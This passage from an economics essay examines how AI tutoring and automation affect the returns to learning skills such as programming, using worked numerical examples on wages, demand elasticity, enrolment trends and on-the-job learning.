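| g′ | Growth in K_e when K grows by one unit |
| ∂²f_A/∂t_A∂K_e | Increase in the skill gained from one more hour when K_e grows by one unit |

Suppose a point of skill A or skill B pays $200 a year, and the last hour spent learning each adds a tenth of a point. The planner then has no reason to move time between them. A little more AI cuts the pay for a point of A by $8 and raises the pay for a point of B by $1. It also raises the skill gained from the last hour by 3 per cent for A and 1 per cent for B.

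The wage term is −$8 × 0.1 − $1 × 0.1, or −$0.90. The teaching term is $200 × 0.003 − $200 × 0.001, or $0.40. The last hour of A is now worth about 50 cents a year less than the last hour of B, so the planner moves some time from A to B.

A loses study time if, relative to B, its wage falls by a larger percentage than its learning productivity rises. A skill can therefore lose study time even though studying it pays better than before. If A's wage fell by only 2 per cent and its learning productivity rose by 3 per cent, an hour spent studying A would be worth 1 per cent more. But an hour spent studying B would be worth 1.5 per cent more, because B's wage rose by 0.5 per cent and its learning productivity by 1 per cent.

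### Peterson's Assumption 7

Under Peterson's other assumptions, A's wage falls as AI spreads, B's wage doesn't, and AI is more helpful for teaching A, at least when the planner values the skills at their original wages. The wage term is then negative and the teaching term starts out positive, but their sum could be positive or negative.

Peterson assumes (Assumption 7) that the wage term outweighs the teaching term at every level of AI above the starting point, however the planner divides the time. He does not derive this from how firms use AI or how students learn, so his result that an informed planner gives A less and less time rests on an assumption about which effect is larger. His small survey suggests that both effects fall on the same skills, but that does not show which is larger. Assumption 7 matters less for whether a school that relies on past wages will teach too much of A,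 since such a school overvalues A in any case.

One argument for the assumption is that the teaching term tends to shrink as A's wage falls, since learning a skill faster is worth less when the skill pays less. But Peterson also assumes that A's wage never falls below some positive level, so the fall must eventually slow down. If AI keeps making A easier to learn, the gains from easier learning can then overtake the losses in pay.

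Suppose the pay for a point of skill is $80 plus $120/(1 + *K*), where *K* is the stock of AI, and each unit of AI adds 0.2 to learning productivity. Without AI, an hour of study produces a tenth of a point. In the last column, learning productivity can't rise above 1.5.

| Stock of AI | Pay for a point | Value of the hour, no ceiling on learning | Value of the hour, with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
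| 0 | $200 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 2 | $120 | $16.80 | $16.80 |
| 5 | $100 | $20.00 | $15.00 |
| 9 | $92 | $25.76 | $13.80 |

Without a ceiling, the fall in pay outweighs easier learning at first, but the reverse is true later. With a ceiling, the value of the hour keeps falling. Assumption 7 therefore holds only if the gains in learning fade or B becomes more valuable quickly enough to keep drawing time away from A.

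There is plausibly a limit to how much AI can ease learning, because students have to practise and remember however good the explanation is. In *StudentBench*, a cheap AI model already produced about as much learning as a far more expensive one. AI that does paid work isn't limited by a student's memory. A floor on the wage is less certain, since a skill that AI performs almost for free might earn close to nothing.

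### How much of the work AI can do

The required gain in learning also depends on how much of the skill's work AI takes over. In the earlier task-based example, programmers do 25 of an economy's 100 tasks and the stock of machines is fixed. Suppose AI takes over their tasks one by one, each time at half the programmers' cost.

| Programmers' tasks that AI takes over | Programmers' wage | Gain in learning productivity that makes up for it |
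|---|---|---|
| 2 of 25 | −7% | 7% |
| 5 of 25 | −17% | 21% |
| 10 of 25 | −36% | 56% |
| 20 of 25 | −77% | 335% |

A learning gain of 20 per cent would nearly make up for losing a fifth of the tasks, but it would hardly help if AI did four-fifths of them. New tasks for programmers, or much cheaper machines, would reduce the loss. It also matters whether the remaining tasks are the difficult ones, as the history of bookkeepers and inventory clerks shows.

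### If the wage falls after graduation

A learner has to spend time studying before she knows what the skill will earn. Suppose the bookkeeper has an AI tutor that makes her learn 30 per cent faster, and programming still pays $200 a point while she is studying. She expects that rate to last, so she studies for 676 hours, reaches 67.6 points and expects to come out $33,800 ahead over five years. The wage drops by 40 per cent in the week she finishes. Her extra pay is $40,560 instead of $67,600, which leaves her $6,760 ahead after the cost of her time.

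If she had foreseen the fall in pay, she would have studied for 243 hours and come out $12,168 ahead, so the wrong forecast cost her $5,408. Without the tutor, it would have cost her $3,200. The mistake costs more with the tutor because easier learning encourages her to study for longer. She is still better off with the tutor, since without it she would have made the same mistake and come out only $4,000 ahead.

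If she hears about the fall in pay partway through, the hours she has already spent should not affect her decision. After 200 hours she should continue to 243, and after 300 she should stop.

A later fall in pay does less harm. If she earns the old wage for two of her five years, an hour of study is worth 1 per cent less than before AI. If she earns the old wage for three years, the hour is worth 9 per cent more, because faster learning outweighs two years of lower pay.

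The length of the course matters for the same reason. Suppose the wage will fall by 40 per cent two years from now, and every graduate uses the skill for five years. An hour of study with the tutor is then worth about 4 per cent less than before AI to someone on a three-month course, and 22 per cent less to someone starting a three-year degree, who will never earn the old wage. A tutor can help by shortening the course. At eight hours a week, the bookkeeper would need 50 weeks to reach 40 points alone but about 30 with the tutor, so she could look for a job nearly five months sooner.

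### Whether she can move to other work

When Steve Jobs announced that Apple would stop supporting Flash, Adobe's widely used software for making web applications, Flash developers had reason to expect their skill to lose value. *The Death of a Technical Skill* (Horton and Tambe, 2025) studied the effects on an online job platform. Demand for Flash work collapsed, but developers left so quickly that the study found no evidence of a fall in pay. Many, especially younger ones, had other skills to fall back on. Developers had also been working partly to gain experience, which they could now expect to be worth less.

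A learner who watched only the pay for Flash would have had no warning. But developers who left Flash could move to other web technologies that were still in demand. If AI lowers the pay for many kinds of programming at once, fewer people will have that option, and pay may fall further.

Graduates' field of study affects how easily they can change occupations. Smeets, Tian and Traiberman (2025), in *Field Choice, Skill Specificity, and Labor Market Disruptions*, used Danish records from 1996 to 2019 to estimate a model in which students choose a field and later choose occupations that involve different tasks. When pay in their occupation falls by 1 per cent, graduates in general fields such as business administration are about six times as likely to leave it as graduates in specialised fields such as healthcare. More than three-quarters of education graduates become teachers, while social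 science graduates spread across many occupations.

Suppose the bookkeeper could use her 67.6 points in another job that pays $160 a year per point, instead of the $120 that programming now pays. Her net gain would be $20,280 instead of $6,760. A specialised skill is therefore a riskier investment than a general one, even if both pay the same today.

Smeets and colleagues also estimate that a 1 per cent rise in the lifetime value of a field raises entry to it by 0.92 per cent. Students therefore respond to expected earnings. But the model assumes that they look ahead, so the estimate can't show that they forecast those earnings well.

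Retraining takes time even when other work exists. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar argue that economies adjust more slowly when a new technology mainly benefits work that requires very different skills from other jobs. Older workers can't easily move into that work, so more of the adjustment waits for young people to enter it. If a student takes a long course to train for such work, the work is more likely to still pay well when the course ends.

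Training places can also run out. In the model in *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), displaced workers enter a retraining system with limited capacity, and faster adoption of AI pushes some of them out of the labour force permanently. Suppose courses can take 1,000 people a year and AI displaces 5,000 in total. If the job losses are spread evenly over five years, everyone can start a course in the year they lose their job. If the losses all come in one year, 4,000 people have to wait, some for four years. An excellent AI tutor is little use to people who give up before a place opens, unless it also lets the courses take more people.

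### How long she will use the skill

A learner who will use a skill for many years gains more from studying it, but she also has more years in which the pay for it can fall. The table compares three learners who have the tutor. Each earns the old wage for two years, and then it drops by 40 per cent.

| Years of use | Total pay for a point before AI | Total pay for a point with AI | Change in the value of an hour of study |
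|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $400 | $400 | +30% |
| 5 | $1,000 | $760 | −1% |
| 20 | $4,000 | $2,560 | −17% |

The last column includes the 30 per cent gain in learning productivity. The person with 20 years ahead loses the most in percentage terms but still has by far the strongest reason to study. Someone who gives less weight to distant earnings would lose less.

Learners near retirement can worry less about a skill's distant future. Horton and Tambe found that older workers were less sensitive to a technology's declining prospects, and suggest that employers could match them with older technologies. But older workers have fewer years to recover the cost of a long course, which is why people in Valdes-Bobes's model spend less time learning as they age. A 60-year-old might sensibly spend a month learning a tool that will be obsolete in five years, while a 22-year-old might do better not to build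 a career on it.

### When nobody knows the future wage

Uncertainty about a wage can discourage study even if the wage is as likely to rise as to fall. Palazzo (2026), in *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, models people who train in one period and earn in the next, without knowing how AI will affect demand for their work. They dislike risk, so they judge a career by this measure:

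**expected log pay − (risk aversion / 2) × variance of log pay**

Palazzo sets risk aversion at 2, which makes the deduction equal to the variance. If the standard deviation of log pay is 0.2, pay could easily turn out 20 per cent higher or lower than expected. The variance is then 0.04, so people treat the career as if it paid 4 per cent less. An AI tutor would have to raise learning productivity by about 4 per cent to compensate for the risk.

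In the calibration to American data, uncertainty reduces employment by up to 7 per cent in architecture, the most uncertain field. The number of people in architecture falls by 4 per cent overall, even though expected demand for them rises. Expected wages rise or fall by no more than 6 per cent in any field, partly because people move between fields in response.

The measurements behind these figures are rough. Palazzo infers expected demand from changes in official employment projections between 2021 and 2024, but those changes had many causes besides AI. Palazzo bases the measure of uncertainty on the gap between the tasks AI could do in an occupation and those it already does, but a wide gap may only mean that the profession is slow to adopt AI. The argument about risk doesn't depend on these measurements, and it applies to anyone who must pay for training before knowing what it will earn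 them.

The bookkeeper can limit the risk by studying in stages, because she would learn the most in the early hours. With the tutor, 100 hours would take her to 26 points, nearly two-fifths of what she would reach in 676 hours. She could then check what programmers earn and whether anyone is hiring beginners before deciding whether to study for another 100 hours.

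## What happens when many people learn the skill at once

If everyone learns a skill faster, more people will have it and it will usually pay less. The bookkeeper could ignore this while she was the only one with a tutor, because one more programmer doesn't lower the wage. But a session with an AI tutor can cost a few cents, so most of the people she will compete with can use one too.

How far the wage falls depends on how much more of the skill employers buy when it gets cheaper. Let *e* be the elasticity of demand for the skill without its minus sign, so employers buy *e* per cent more when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose the same number of people study for the same hours as before, and AI multiplies the skill each of them gains by *a*. Employers will buy all of it only if the wage falls to *a*^(−1/*e*) times its old level. Each person has *a* times as much skill to sell at that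 wage, so:

**change in each learner's earnings from the skill = a × a^(−1/e) = a^(1 − 1/e)**

Before AI, the bookkeeper's 400 hours of study gave her 40 points, worth $8,000 a year at $200 a point. With a tutor that makes learning 30 per cent faster, she would gain 52 points in the same time. The table leaves out any programming that AI does itself.

| Who has the tutor | Elasticity of demand | Pay for a point | Her yearly earnings from the skill | Change |
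|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only her | Any | $200 | $10,400 | +30% |
| Everyone | 0.5 | $118 | $6,154 | −23% |
| Everyone | 1 | $154 | $8,000 | 0% |
| Everyone | 2 | $175 | $9,121 | +14% |

Refusing the tutor would not protect her from the lower price. With an elasticity of 0.5, she would sell 40 points at the new price and earn $4,734, compared with $6,154 if she used the tutor. Every learner therefore has a good reason to use it, even though they all earn less when everyone does.

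The loss is smaller if people can choose how long they study. On her learning curve, everyone would cut their study time by 16 per cent, and at an elasticity of 0.5 earnings would fall by 16 per cent instead of 23. But easier learning may also attract newcomers. If 10 per cent more people took up programming and everyone studied for the original hours, earnings would fall by 36 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, and rise by 9 per cent instead of 14 at an elasticity of 2.

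The first people to learn with AI earn more even when demand is inelastic. Suppose they make up a tenth of all programmers and the elasticity is 0.5. The total supply of skill rises by only 3 per cent, so the wage falls by about 6 per cent. Those who learned with AI earn 23 per cent more than they would have otherwise, while everyone who learned the old way earns 6 per cent less. The gain from learning with AI disappears once nearly half the profession has done so. A trial of an AI tutor can't detect these effects, because a few hundred better-taught students are too few to change the wage.

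### What makes demand elastic

Demand for custom stock-tracking software is more elastic than demand for translated safety manuals. A manufacturer that needs its manual in German won't order a second translation because the price has halved, but a small shop that tracks its stock on paper might buy custom software at half the price. Demand for such software also becomes more elastic over time, because firms need a while to find new uses for a skill that has become cheap.

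Employers can also use a cheaper skill in place of machines. In the standard theory of labour demand, with competitive firms that can buy any number of machines at a constant price:

**e = s × η + (1 − s) × σ**

Here *s* is the skill's share of the product's cost, *η* is the elasticity of demand for the product, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between the skill and machines. In the same theory, cheaper machines raise demand for the skill only if *η* is greater than *σ*.

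*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) uses the Jevons paradox to explain when AI might increase demand for people. The paradox, an observation from 1865, is that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount consumed. Demand for workers can rise in the same way if customers buy much more as the price drops and machines can't easily replace the human part of the work. Steele and Cruz contrast an anaesthetist, who needs monitoring equipment to do the job, with an interpreter at a public event, whom live translation software can replace.

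The table compares two skills that each account for half the cost of a product.

| | *η* | *σ* | *e* | Effect on hiring if machines become 10% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers want much more, machines replace people poorly | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | +7.5% |
| Customers want little more, machines replace people easily | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | −7.5% |

Employers would absorb many new learners equally well in both cases, and a 30 per cent rise in everyone's skill would raise earnings by about 5 per cent. Yet cheaper AI helps people with the first skill and harms people with the second. Elastic demand doesn't protect workers from automation, and automation can even be what makes demand elastic. If AI could do a point's worth of programming for $60 a year, employers would hire any number of people at $60 a point but nobody at $61. The bookkeeper's 52 points would then earn $3,120 a year, however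 many other people learned to program.

### Who gains when learners lose

Employers and their customers gain more than the learners lose. At an elasticity of 0.5, employers pay the bookkeeper about $1,850 a year less than before. They also get 12 more points of skill from her, worth about another $1,850. Their total gain of about $3,700 is twice her loss. Firms' owners receive this gain at first, but customers get it as competition lowers prices. Other workers also benefit if good software makes them more productive.

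Faster learning therefore makes the economy as a whole richer, even when it makes the people who study poorer.

### Chandar's case for investing in learning

In *Learning is Augmentation*, Bharat Chandar, one of the economists behind the American payroll study, argues that AI for learning is a good investment in almost any future. He first distinguishes automation, which shrinks the set of tasks people do, from augmentation, which enlarges it. Learning always enlarges it, because a person who has learned something can do more than before.

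The United States extended secondary schooling from a small elite to most teenagers in about a generation, and real wages rose broadly over the following decades. Chandar thinks AI could have at least as large an effect because it could speed up learning itself, whereas people in the past mostly gained knowledge by staying in school longer. He worked through a Stanford course on deep learning with Claude and felt he had learned in a week what would usually have taken months.

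He also doubts that developers can build AI that assists workers but can't replace them, because each new model is better than the last at almost everything. Better teaching is a safer aim. If AI spreads slowly through workplaces, better-educated people will still produce more. If it displaces workers, they can retrain faster. If machines end up doing most of the work, people will have knowledge to enjoy in their free time.

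People who can do more don't necessarily earn more, because their pay also depends on how many others can do the same thing. With an elasticity below 1, a better-taught profession earns less in total. Learning is much more likely to raise pay when people learn many different skills. In the earlier economy of 100 tasks, if only the programmers become 30 per cent more skilled, pay rises by about 7 per cent for both programmers and nurses. If the nurses also become 30 per cent more skilled, pay rises by 22 per cent for both groups, because each group's extra output raises demand for the other's work.

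Mass schooling was broad in this way. Fewer than 10 per cent of young Americans finished secondary school in 1910, and by 1940 high schools enrolled 73 per cent of those aged 14 to 17. Chandar takes this history from *The Race Between Education and Technology* by Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz. In their account, technology raises demand for educated workers and schools raise the supply. The extra pay for education shrinks when supply grows faster than demand. Chandar notes that inequality fell as schooling spread, which fits that account. The history supports his claim about the general level of wages, but a diploma also became less of an advantage as more people had one.

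The technology of that period raised demand for people who could read a blueprint or keep accounts, but it couldn't do those things itself. AI can do much of the programming that it teaches. Suppose AI at work cuts what employers will pay for any given amount of programming by 40 per cent. The bookkeeper's earnings from the skill would fall from $8,000 to $6,240 if she alone had the tutor. If everyone had it, they would fall to $5,473 at an elasticity of 2 and $3,692 at an elasticity of 0.5. The added skill would still raise output, so Chandar could be right that the investment is worthwhile for society, even if the people who spend their evenings learning lose out.

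His reply about displaced workers is stronger, because retraining takes people out of a crowded skill. The Industrial Revolution took 50 to 70 years to raise wages broadly, and he hopes AI-assisted retraining could speed up this adjustment. About 60 million Americans, a third of the workforce, change jobs each year, so learning a new job even slightly faster would save a lot of time in total.

Suppose the economy of 100 tasks has 25 programmers and 50 nurses on equal pay, and machines take over 5 of the programmers' 25 tasks. Ignoring any growth in output, programmers' pay falls by 20 per cent. If one programmer in seven then retrains as a nurse, pay in both jobs settles at about 7 per cent below its old level. Retraining raises pay equally for the programmers who stay and those who leave, but shifts part of the loss to the nurses.

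Smeets and colleagues simulated the spread of AI in Denmark with a model in which wages depend on how many people work in each occupation. Average lifetime income among graduates rises by 13.3 per cent if students keep choosing the same fields, and by 15.4 per cent if they can switch within current admission limits. Without those limits it rises by 24.6 per cent, though some of that gain comes from opening up popular courses, which would lead a fifth of students to change fields even without AI. About 40 per cent of people lose income in all three simulations.

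### Gluts and shortages

Pay for a skill can also rise and fall because many students respond to current pay at the same time. In the 1970s the economist Richard Freeman explained the market for engineers with a *cobweb model*, which the National Academies' *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) describes. High pay attracts many students, who graduate together years later and push pay down. The low pay then deters new students, which causes a shortage. The model is named for the shape this cycle makes on a supply and demand graph.

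Suppose 1,000 engineers normally graduate each year from a four-year course and start on $80,000. Employers hire only new graduates. Each 1 per cent rise in pay attracts 1 per cent more students, and each 1 per cent rise in the number of graduates lowers pay by half a per cent. A brief shortage then lifts starting pay to $96,000.

| Year | Graduates | Starting pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $96,000 |
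| 4 | 1,200 | $72,000 |
| 8 | 900 | $84,000 |
| 12 | 1,050 | $78,000 |

Students who enrol in year 0, attracted by pay of $96,000, end up earning $72,000, and those who enrol when pay is lowest do best. If demand were less elastic, the swings in pay would grow instead of fading. Engineering is prone to such cycles, according to Kuehn and Salzman, because its long, tightly prescribed curriculum delays new supply and firms can't easily find a substitute for engineers in the meantime, so pay can rise a long way. AI tutoring could shorten the cycle if it shortened courses, because students would then choose based on more recent information.

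Real students seem to look further ahead than those in the cobweb model. In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Ryoo and Rosen (2004) compared several kinds of expectations, including one based only on current wages. They found that enrolment in engineering responded strongly to career prospects, and that a model in which students partly forecast future demand fit the American data reasonably well. According to an account by the National Academies, forward-looking students would make supply less volatile than the cobweb model predicts. Ryoo and Rosen therefore warned governments against subsidising technical training ahead of demand unless officials know more about the future market than students and employers do.

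Pay is harder to forecast when AI may be the reason it is low. After a glut, pay recovers as students leave, so a beginner might do well to enrol while others are avoiding the subject. If AI has taken over the work, pay may stay low however few people enrol. The bookkeeper can't tell from the wage which of these is happening, and in programming both probably are. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computer science undergraduates grew from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 a year later, according to MarketWatch (2026). Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in their final year and 34 in the year below.

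The people who enrolled near the peak are now all looking for work at the same time. Someone who starts in 2026 will compete with fewer graduates, but that may not help much. With the numbers in the engineering example, a 12 per cent drop in graduates would raise starting pay by 6 per cent, which would offset the effect of only a little automation.

### Enrolment in computing

American enrolment in computing is falling fast while total enrolment is steady. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) gives these changes from autumn 2025 to autumn 2026.

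| | Computer and information sciences | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates at four-year colleges | −12.4% | +6.2% |
| Undergraduates at two-year colleges | −12.3% | +4.3% |
| Graduate students | −10.4% | +2.0% |

These are early figures, from about 46 per cent of institutions. Palmer and Knott write in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* (2026) that new caps on graduate student loans took effect this year, which may explain part of the fall among graduate students but not among undergraduates. Undergraduate computing enrolment at four-year colleges was already down 8.4 per cent in spring 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026).

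Some of the fall comes from students who leave after starting. Of those who began a bachelor's degree in computer science in autumn 2024, 85.0 per cent were still in college a year later, the lowest rate among the ten largest fields. The rate in engineering was 93.1 per cent.

Others may have moved to a related subject. The National Student Clearinghouse reports strong growth in data science and data analytics, which together had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025. Smeets and colleagues found a similar tendency in Denmark. A quarter of the students who would leave engineering if its expected earnings fell would switch to physics, mathematics or life sciences, although these fields have only 5.5 per cent of all students. Students who move from programming to data analysis may still be learning skills close to what AI can do.

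### Enrolment in foreign languages

Foreign-language enrolments at American colleges were falling long before ChatGPT. The Modern Language Association counted 1.18 million in autumn 2021, down from a peak of 1.67 million in 2009, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) reported. The total fell by 16.6 per cent between 2016 and 2021, with German down by a third and French by nearly a quarter. The 2021 census is the latest, according to AAC&U, an association of American colleges, so we can't tell from it whether AI has sped up the decline. The number of students majoring in the humanities as a whole fell by 28 per cent between 2015 and 2025, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but much of that period also came before generative AI.

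In China, universities are closing language courses and giving AI as a reason. *这是今年跌得最惨的专业* ("This is the major that fell hardest this year"; Ma Jiangbo, 2026) reports that East China Normal University stopped admitting undergraduates to translation and German in 2025, and that Beijing Language and Culture University closed seven master's tracks in translation to new students. As evidence, the column also cites the earnings of language graduates from the class of 2023, which were below the national average. Those students chose their degrees years before ChatGPT's release and graduated only months after it, so AI is unlikely to be the main reason for their low pay.

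Ma Liang (2026), a professor at Peking University, reports in *AI来了，不止外语专业会消失* ("AI is here, and foreign languages won't be the only major to disappear") that language departments are struggling to recruit students, but top specialists are still hard to find. Ma also recalls that Chinese people who had studied English had to switch to Russian after 1949, and those who had studied Russian later had to learn other languages. Demand for a language can therefore collapse and return for reasons no student could forecast. A university that closes its German department would need years to rebuild it, which could turn a temporary glut of German speakers into a long shortage.

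### Whether students are responding to AI

Students appear to be avoiding computing, but not AI-exposed subjects in general. *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?* (Light, 2026) compared enrolment across fields at more than 1,000 American colleges, measuring each field's exposure by the overlap between the tasks in its course descriptions and the tasks that language models can do. By 2025–26, enrolment had fallen by about 1.5 per cent for each standard deviation of exposure. The effect is small, and part of it comes from an older decline in English, but it has grown each year since ChatGPT's release. Computer science's share of enrolment fell for the first time in twenty years.

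*College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis which found that computer science and computer programming each lost more than 10 per cent of their students in 2025–26, while health care and engineering grew by about 3 per cent on average. Goldman's economists found no such pattern before 2024–25. They think students may be reacting faster than in past transitions, when students took a few years to see how earlier graduates had fared.

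The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from similar enrolment data. Enrolment in the fifth of degrees most exposed to AI was 8 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2017, because growth in engineering and other subjects outweighed the fall in computer science. Enrolment in more exposed degrees tended to grow more slowly between 2024 and 2025, but the relationship narrowly missed statistical significance. The disagreement is largely about engineering, which the paper's index classes as highly exposed but students seem to regard as safe.

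Surveys show that AI is making some students reconsider what to study, but they don't show a clear shift towards or away from computing. In October 2025, 42 per cent of American bachelor's students told Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* survey that AI had made them think at least a fair amount about changing their major. That figure would include both students considering leaving computing out of fear and students considering joining it to learn about AI. Among 80 high-school students in *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), 11 per cent said generative AI had made them keener to study computing and 10 per cent said it had put them off. *This Time It's Different* (Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2023) examined young people's behaviour instead of their stated views. After ChatGPT's release, their searches for apprenticeships declined most in occupations that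 demand a lot of thinking or language.

None of this evidence shows whether students are responding to AI or to the weak market for new programmers. Students respond to job markets even without AI, and a Federal Reserve (2025) note cites several studies in which enrolment at two-year colleges followed local demand for particular occupations. An experiment registered by Chuan (2026), in *Adapting to AI*, should give a clearer answer. A randomly chosen group of undergraduates will learn how generative AI has changed various occupations, and university records will then show which courses and majors they choose.

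## When AI takes over the work people learn from

AI can make a skill harder to learn if it takes over the junior work in which people used to practise it. Economists call this kind of practice "learning by doing". For example, junior lawyers learn to advise clients by reviewing contracts for years, and data scientists learn which data to distrust by working with a lot of it.

With the tutor, the bookkeeper's 400 hours of study give her 52 points of programming skill instead of 40. Suppose her first two years in a programming job would add another 60 if she did all the junior tasks. She learns less if AI does some of those tasks.

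| | Points from study | Points from the job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Tutor, and she does all the junior tasks | 52 | 60 | 112 |
| Tutor, and AI does a fifth of them | 52 | 48 | 100 |
| Tutor, and AI does half of them | 52 | 30 | 82 |

In the last row, she spends as much time studying and working as she would have without AI, but ends up with 18 per cent less skill. Her learning productivity over her whole training has therefore fallen to 0.82. Learning has become harder overall, so it can't make up for a lower wage. A trial of the tutor would miss this because it would measure only the points she gains from study.

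The example assumes that every junior task teaches her equally. If AI took over only file reformatting, she might learn faster because she would have more time for harder work. In Shen and Tamkin's study, developers with AI got less practice at fixing errors, which is more useful practice than reformatting files.

Skilled people need practice too. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a 2025 study of experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel called adenomas. After they began routinely working with AI, their adenoma detection rate without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

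### One technology, two possible outcomes

AI can also create junior work. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, model an economy in which the same technology takes over existing tasks and helps managers create new ones. People start as workers and later become managers. Workers learn from the range of tasks that machines leave to them:

**growth in a worker's skill = δ × (all tasks − tasks done by machines)**

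Here *δ* measures how quickly people learn from their work. Firms automate a task whenever the technology costs less than a worker. Managers create new tasks by combining their skill with the technology, so they create more when they are skilled or the technology is cheap. Each worker chooses when to become a manager, and her skill stops growing once she does.

The table uses invented numbers to show two economies that face the same fall in the price of AI. Each task left to workers adds 0.05 percentage points to their yearly skill growth.

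| | All tasks | Done by machines | Left to workers | Yearly growth in skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First economy, before | 100 | 30 | 70 | 3.5% |
| First economy, after | 130 | 45 | 85 | 4.25% |
| Second economy, before | 70 | 50 | 20 | 1% |
| Second economy, after | 72 | 62 | 10 | 0.5% |

Firms automate more tasks in both economies. But managers in the first are skilled enough to create 30 new tasks with the cheaper technology, while those in the second can create only 2.

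Afrouzi and colleagues find that both outcomes can be stable even when the two economies have identical people and technology. Where workers learn quickly, they put off becoming managers because they would stop learning. Skilled workers are therefore plentiful, which holds down the pay for a unit of their skill and gives firms less reason to automate. Where workers learn slowly, they become managers almost immediately. The few remaining workers are expensive, so firms automate more of their tasks and leave even less work to learn from. Good starting pay could therefore mislead a beginner, because workers earn more per unit of skill in the economy where they learn less.

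If technology becomes cheap enough, an economy can always end up with machines doing all the existing tasks and nobody learning on the job. Afrouzi and colleagues call this a human-capital trap. At the same price, an economy with a large capacity for learning by doing could instead settle at a high rate of learning. If that capacity is small, each price usually has only one possible outcome, and cheap enough technology ends learning on the job.

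The model compares economies that have settled down, so it can't show which outcome a real economy would reach or how long it would take. The numbers in its simulation are illustrative. For example, the death rate is 1 per cent, which would mean an average career of 100 years if the periods are years.

### Why no firm or worker corrects it

A firm that kept junior tasks for people would pay the full cost, while much of the benefit would go to others. In the model, a worker's skill is equally useful to every firm in the industry, and each firm is too small to affect how fast the industry's workers learn. Firms also have little to gain from the outcome with more learning. In the simulation, their profits are nearly the same in either outcome, while new workers can expect much better lives when there is more learning.

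A worker could offer to take lower pay in return for more junior tasks. But if she is one of 500 programmers, her pay cut won't change the company's decision to buy an AI system. Hundreds of colleagues would have to take a cut too, and each would be better off leaving it to the others.

Firms therefore automate too many tasks and create too few. Afrouzi and colleagues would correct this by taxing the profits from automation and subsidising what firms spend on creating tasks. The tax and the subsidy have the same rate because automating one task and failing to create one both leave workers with one task fewer to learn from:

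**rate = 1 − (1 − κ)^(η − 1)**

In this formula, *κ* is the share of a worker's wage that a planner would ignore when comparing her with a machine, because others gain when workers learn. The elasticity of demand for each product is *η*, which is 4 in the simulation. If *κ* were 5 per cent, the tax and the subsidy would both be about 14 per cent.

A tax on all AI would slow automation, but it would also discourage managers from using AI to create work. A wage subsidy would discourage automation and encourage firms to create work, but firms would then produce too much with the workers they have. The recommended pair of policies would be hard to administer, because a company may use a single AI subscription both to replace junior programmers and to develop a product that needs them. A tax office would have to work out how much of the company's profit came from each use.

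### Learning from worse mentors

Automation can slow learning even if every beginner still finds a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models novices who work beside an expert and reach that expert's skill level. If AI lets the best engineers work with fewer beginners, more beginners have to learn from weaker engineers. Those beginners later become weaker mentors, so the best methods spread more slowly.

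In Ide's numerical example, each expert needs 1.7 novices until automation reduces that to 1.2. Output immediately rises by 68 per cent, partly because weaker experts can now find staff and start producing. But growth falls from 30 to 10 per cent per period. By the third period, output is slightly lower than it would have been without automation. That would take about 30 years if a period is a decade, as the discount factor suggests.

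The market fails because beginners can't pay for a good mentor. A beginner might gladly pay to work beside the best engineer in the city, but she has no savings, and she can't borrow against her future skills because a bank couldn't seize them if she defaulted. The most she can do is work for nothing. Once pay for the best places has fallen to zero, the experts who offer them can't collect the rest of what the training is worth, so they automate too readily. Ide interprets zero pay loosely, to include the very long hours of junior bankers and lawyers.

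Automation could instead speed up learning if it saved experts so much supervision time that they took on more projects and more novices in total. New tasks that need novices would also speed up learning, and automating tasks from which novices learn nothing would not slow it. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement. He cites Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 per cent relative to other firms, while senior employment was unaffected.

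That study doesn't show where the missing juniors went, and direct evidence that AI moves them to worse mentors is scarce. But research on other shocks suggests that a first job has lasting effects. Economists who enter a weak academic job market start at lower-ranked institutions, and their later research suffers. In Spain, young people who happened to get their first job at a larger firm earned more for years afterwards. So even if two employers offer the bookkeeper the same salary, she should care who would check her code.

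### Paying for training with routine work

Routine work often pays for a beginner's training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano describes law firms that bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. This revenue lets a firm recover the cost of training her before a rival can hire her away. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm needs another reason to train new associates.

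But AI can also make fully trained people more productive, which gives beginners more to learn and firms more to gain from teaching them. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) compares the two effects using the "expertise leverage ratio", which is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below *e*, training gets shorter and may stop.

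A simplified version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a trainee works unpaid and can leave at any time with what she already knows. The firm teaches her gradually, because she would leave if it taught her everything in the first week. She stays only if finishing is worth at least as much to her as leaving. Let *Y* be the yearly output of a fully trained person and *r* the rate at which everyone discounts the future. Then, with *u* years of training left, the firm can let her know enough to produce *Y* × *e*^(−*ru*) a year. Adding up her output over *T* years of training and discounting it gives:

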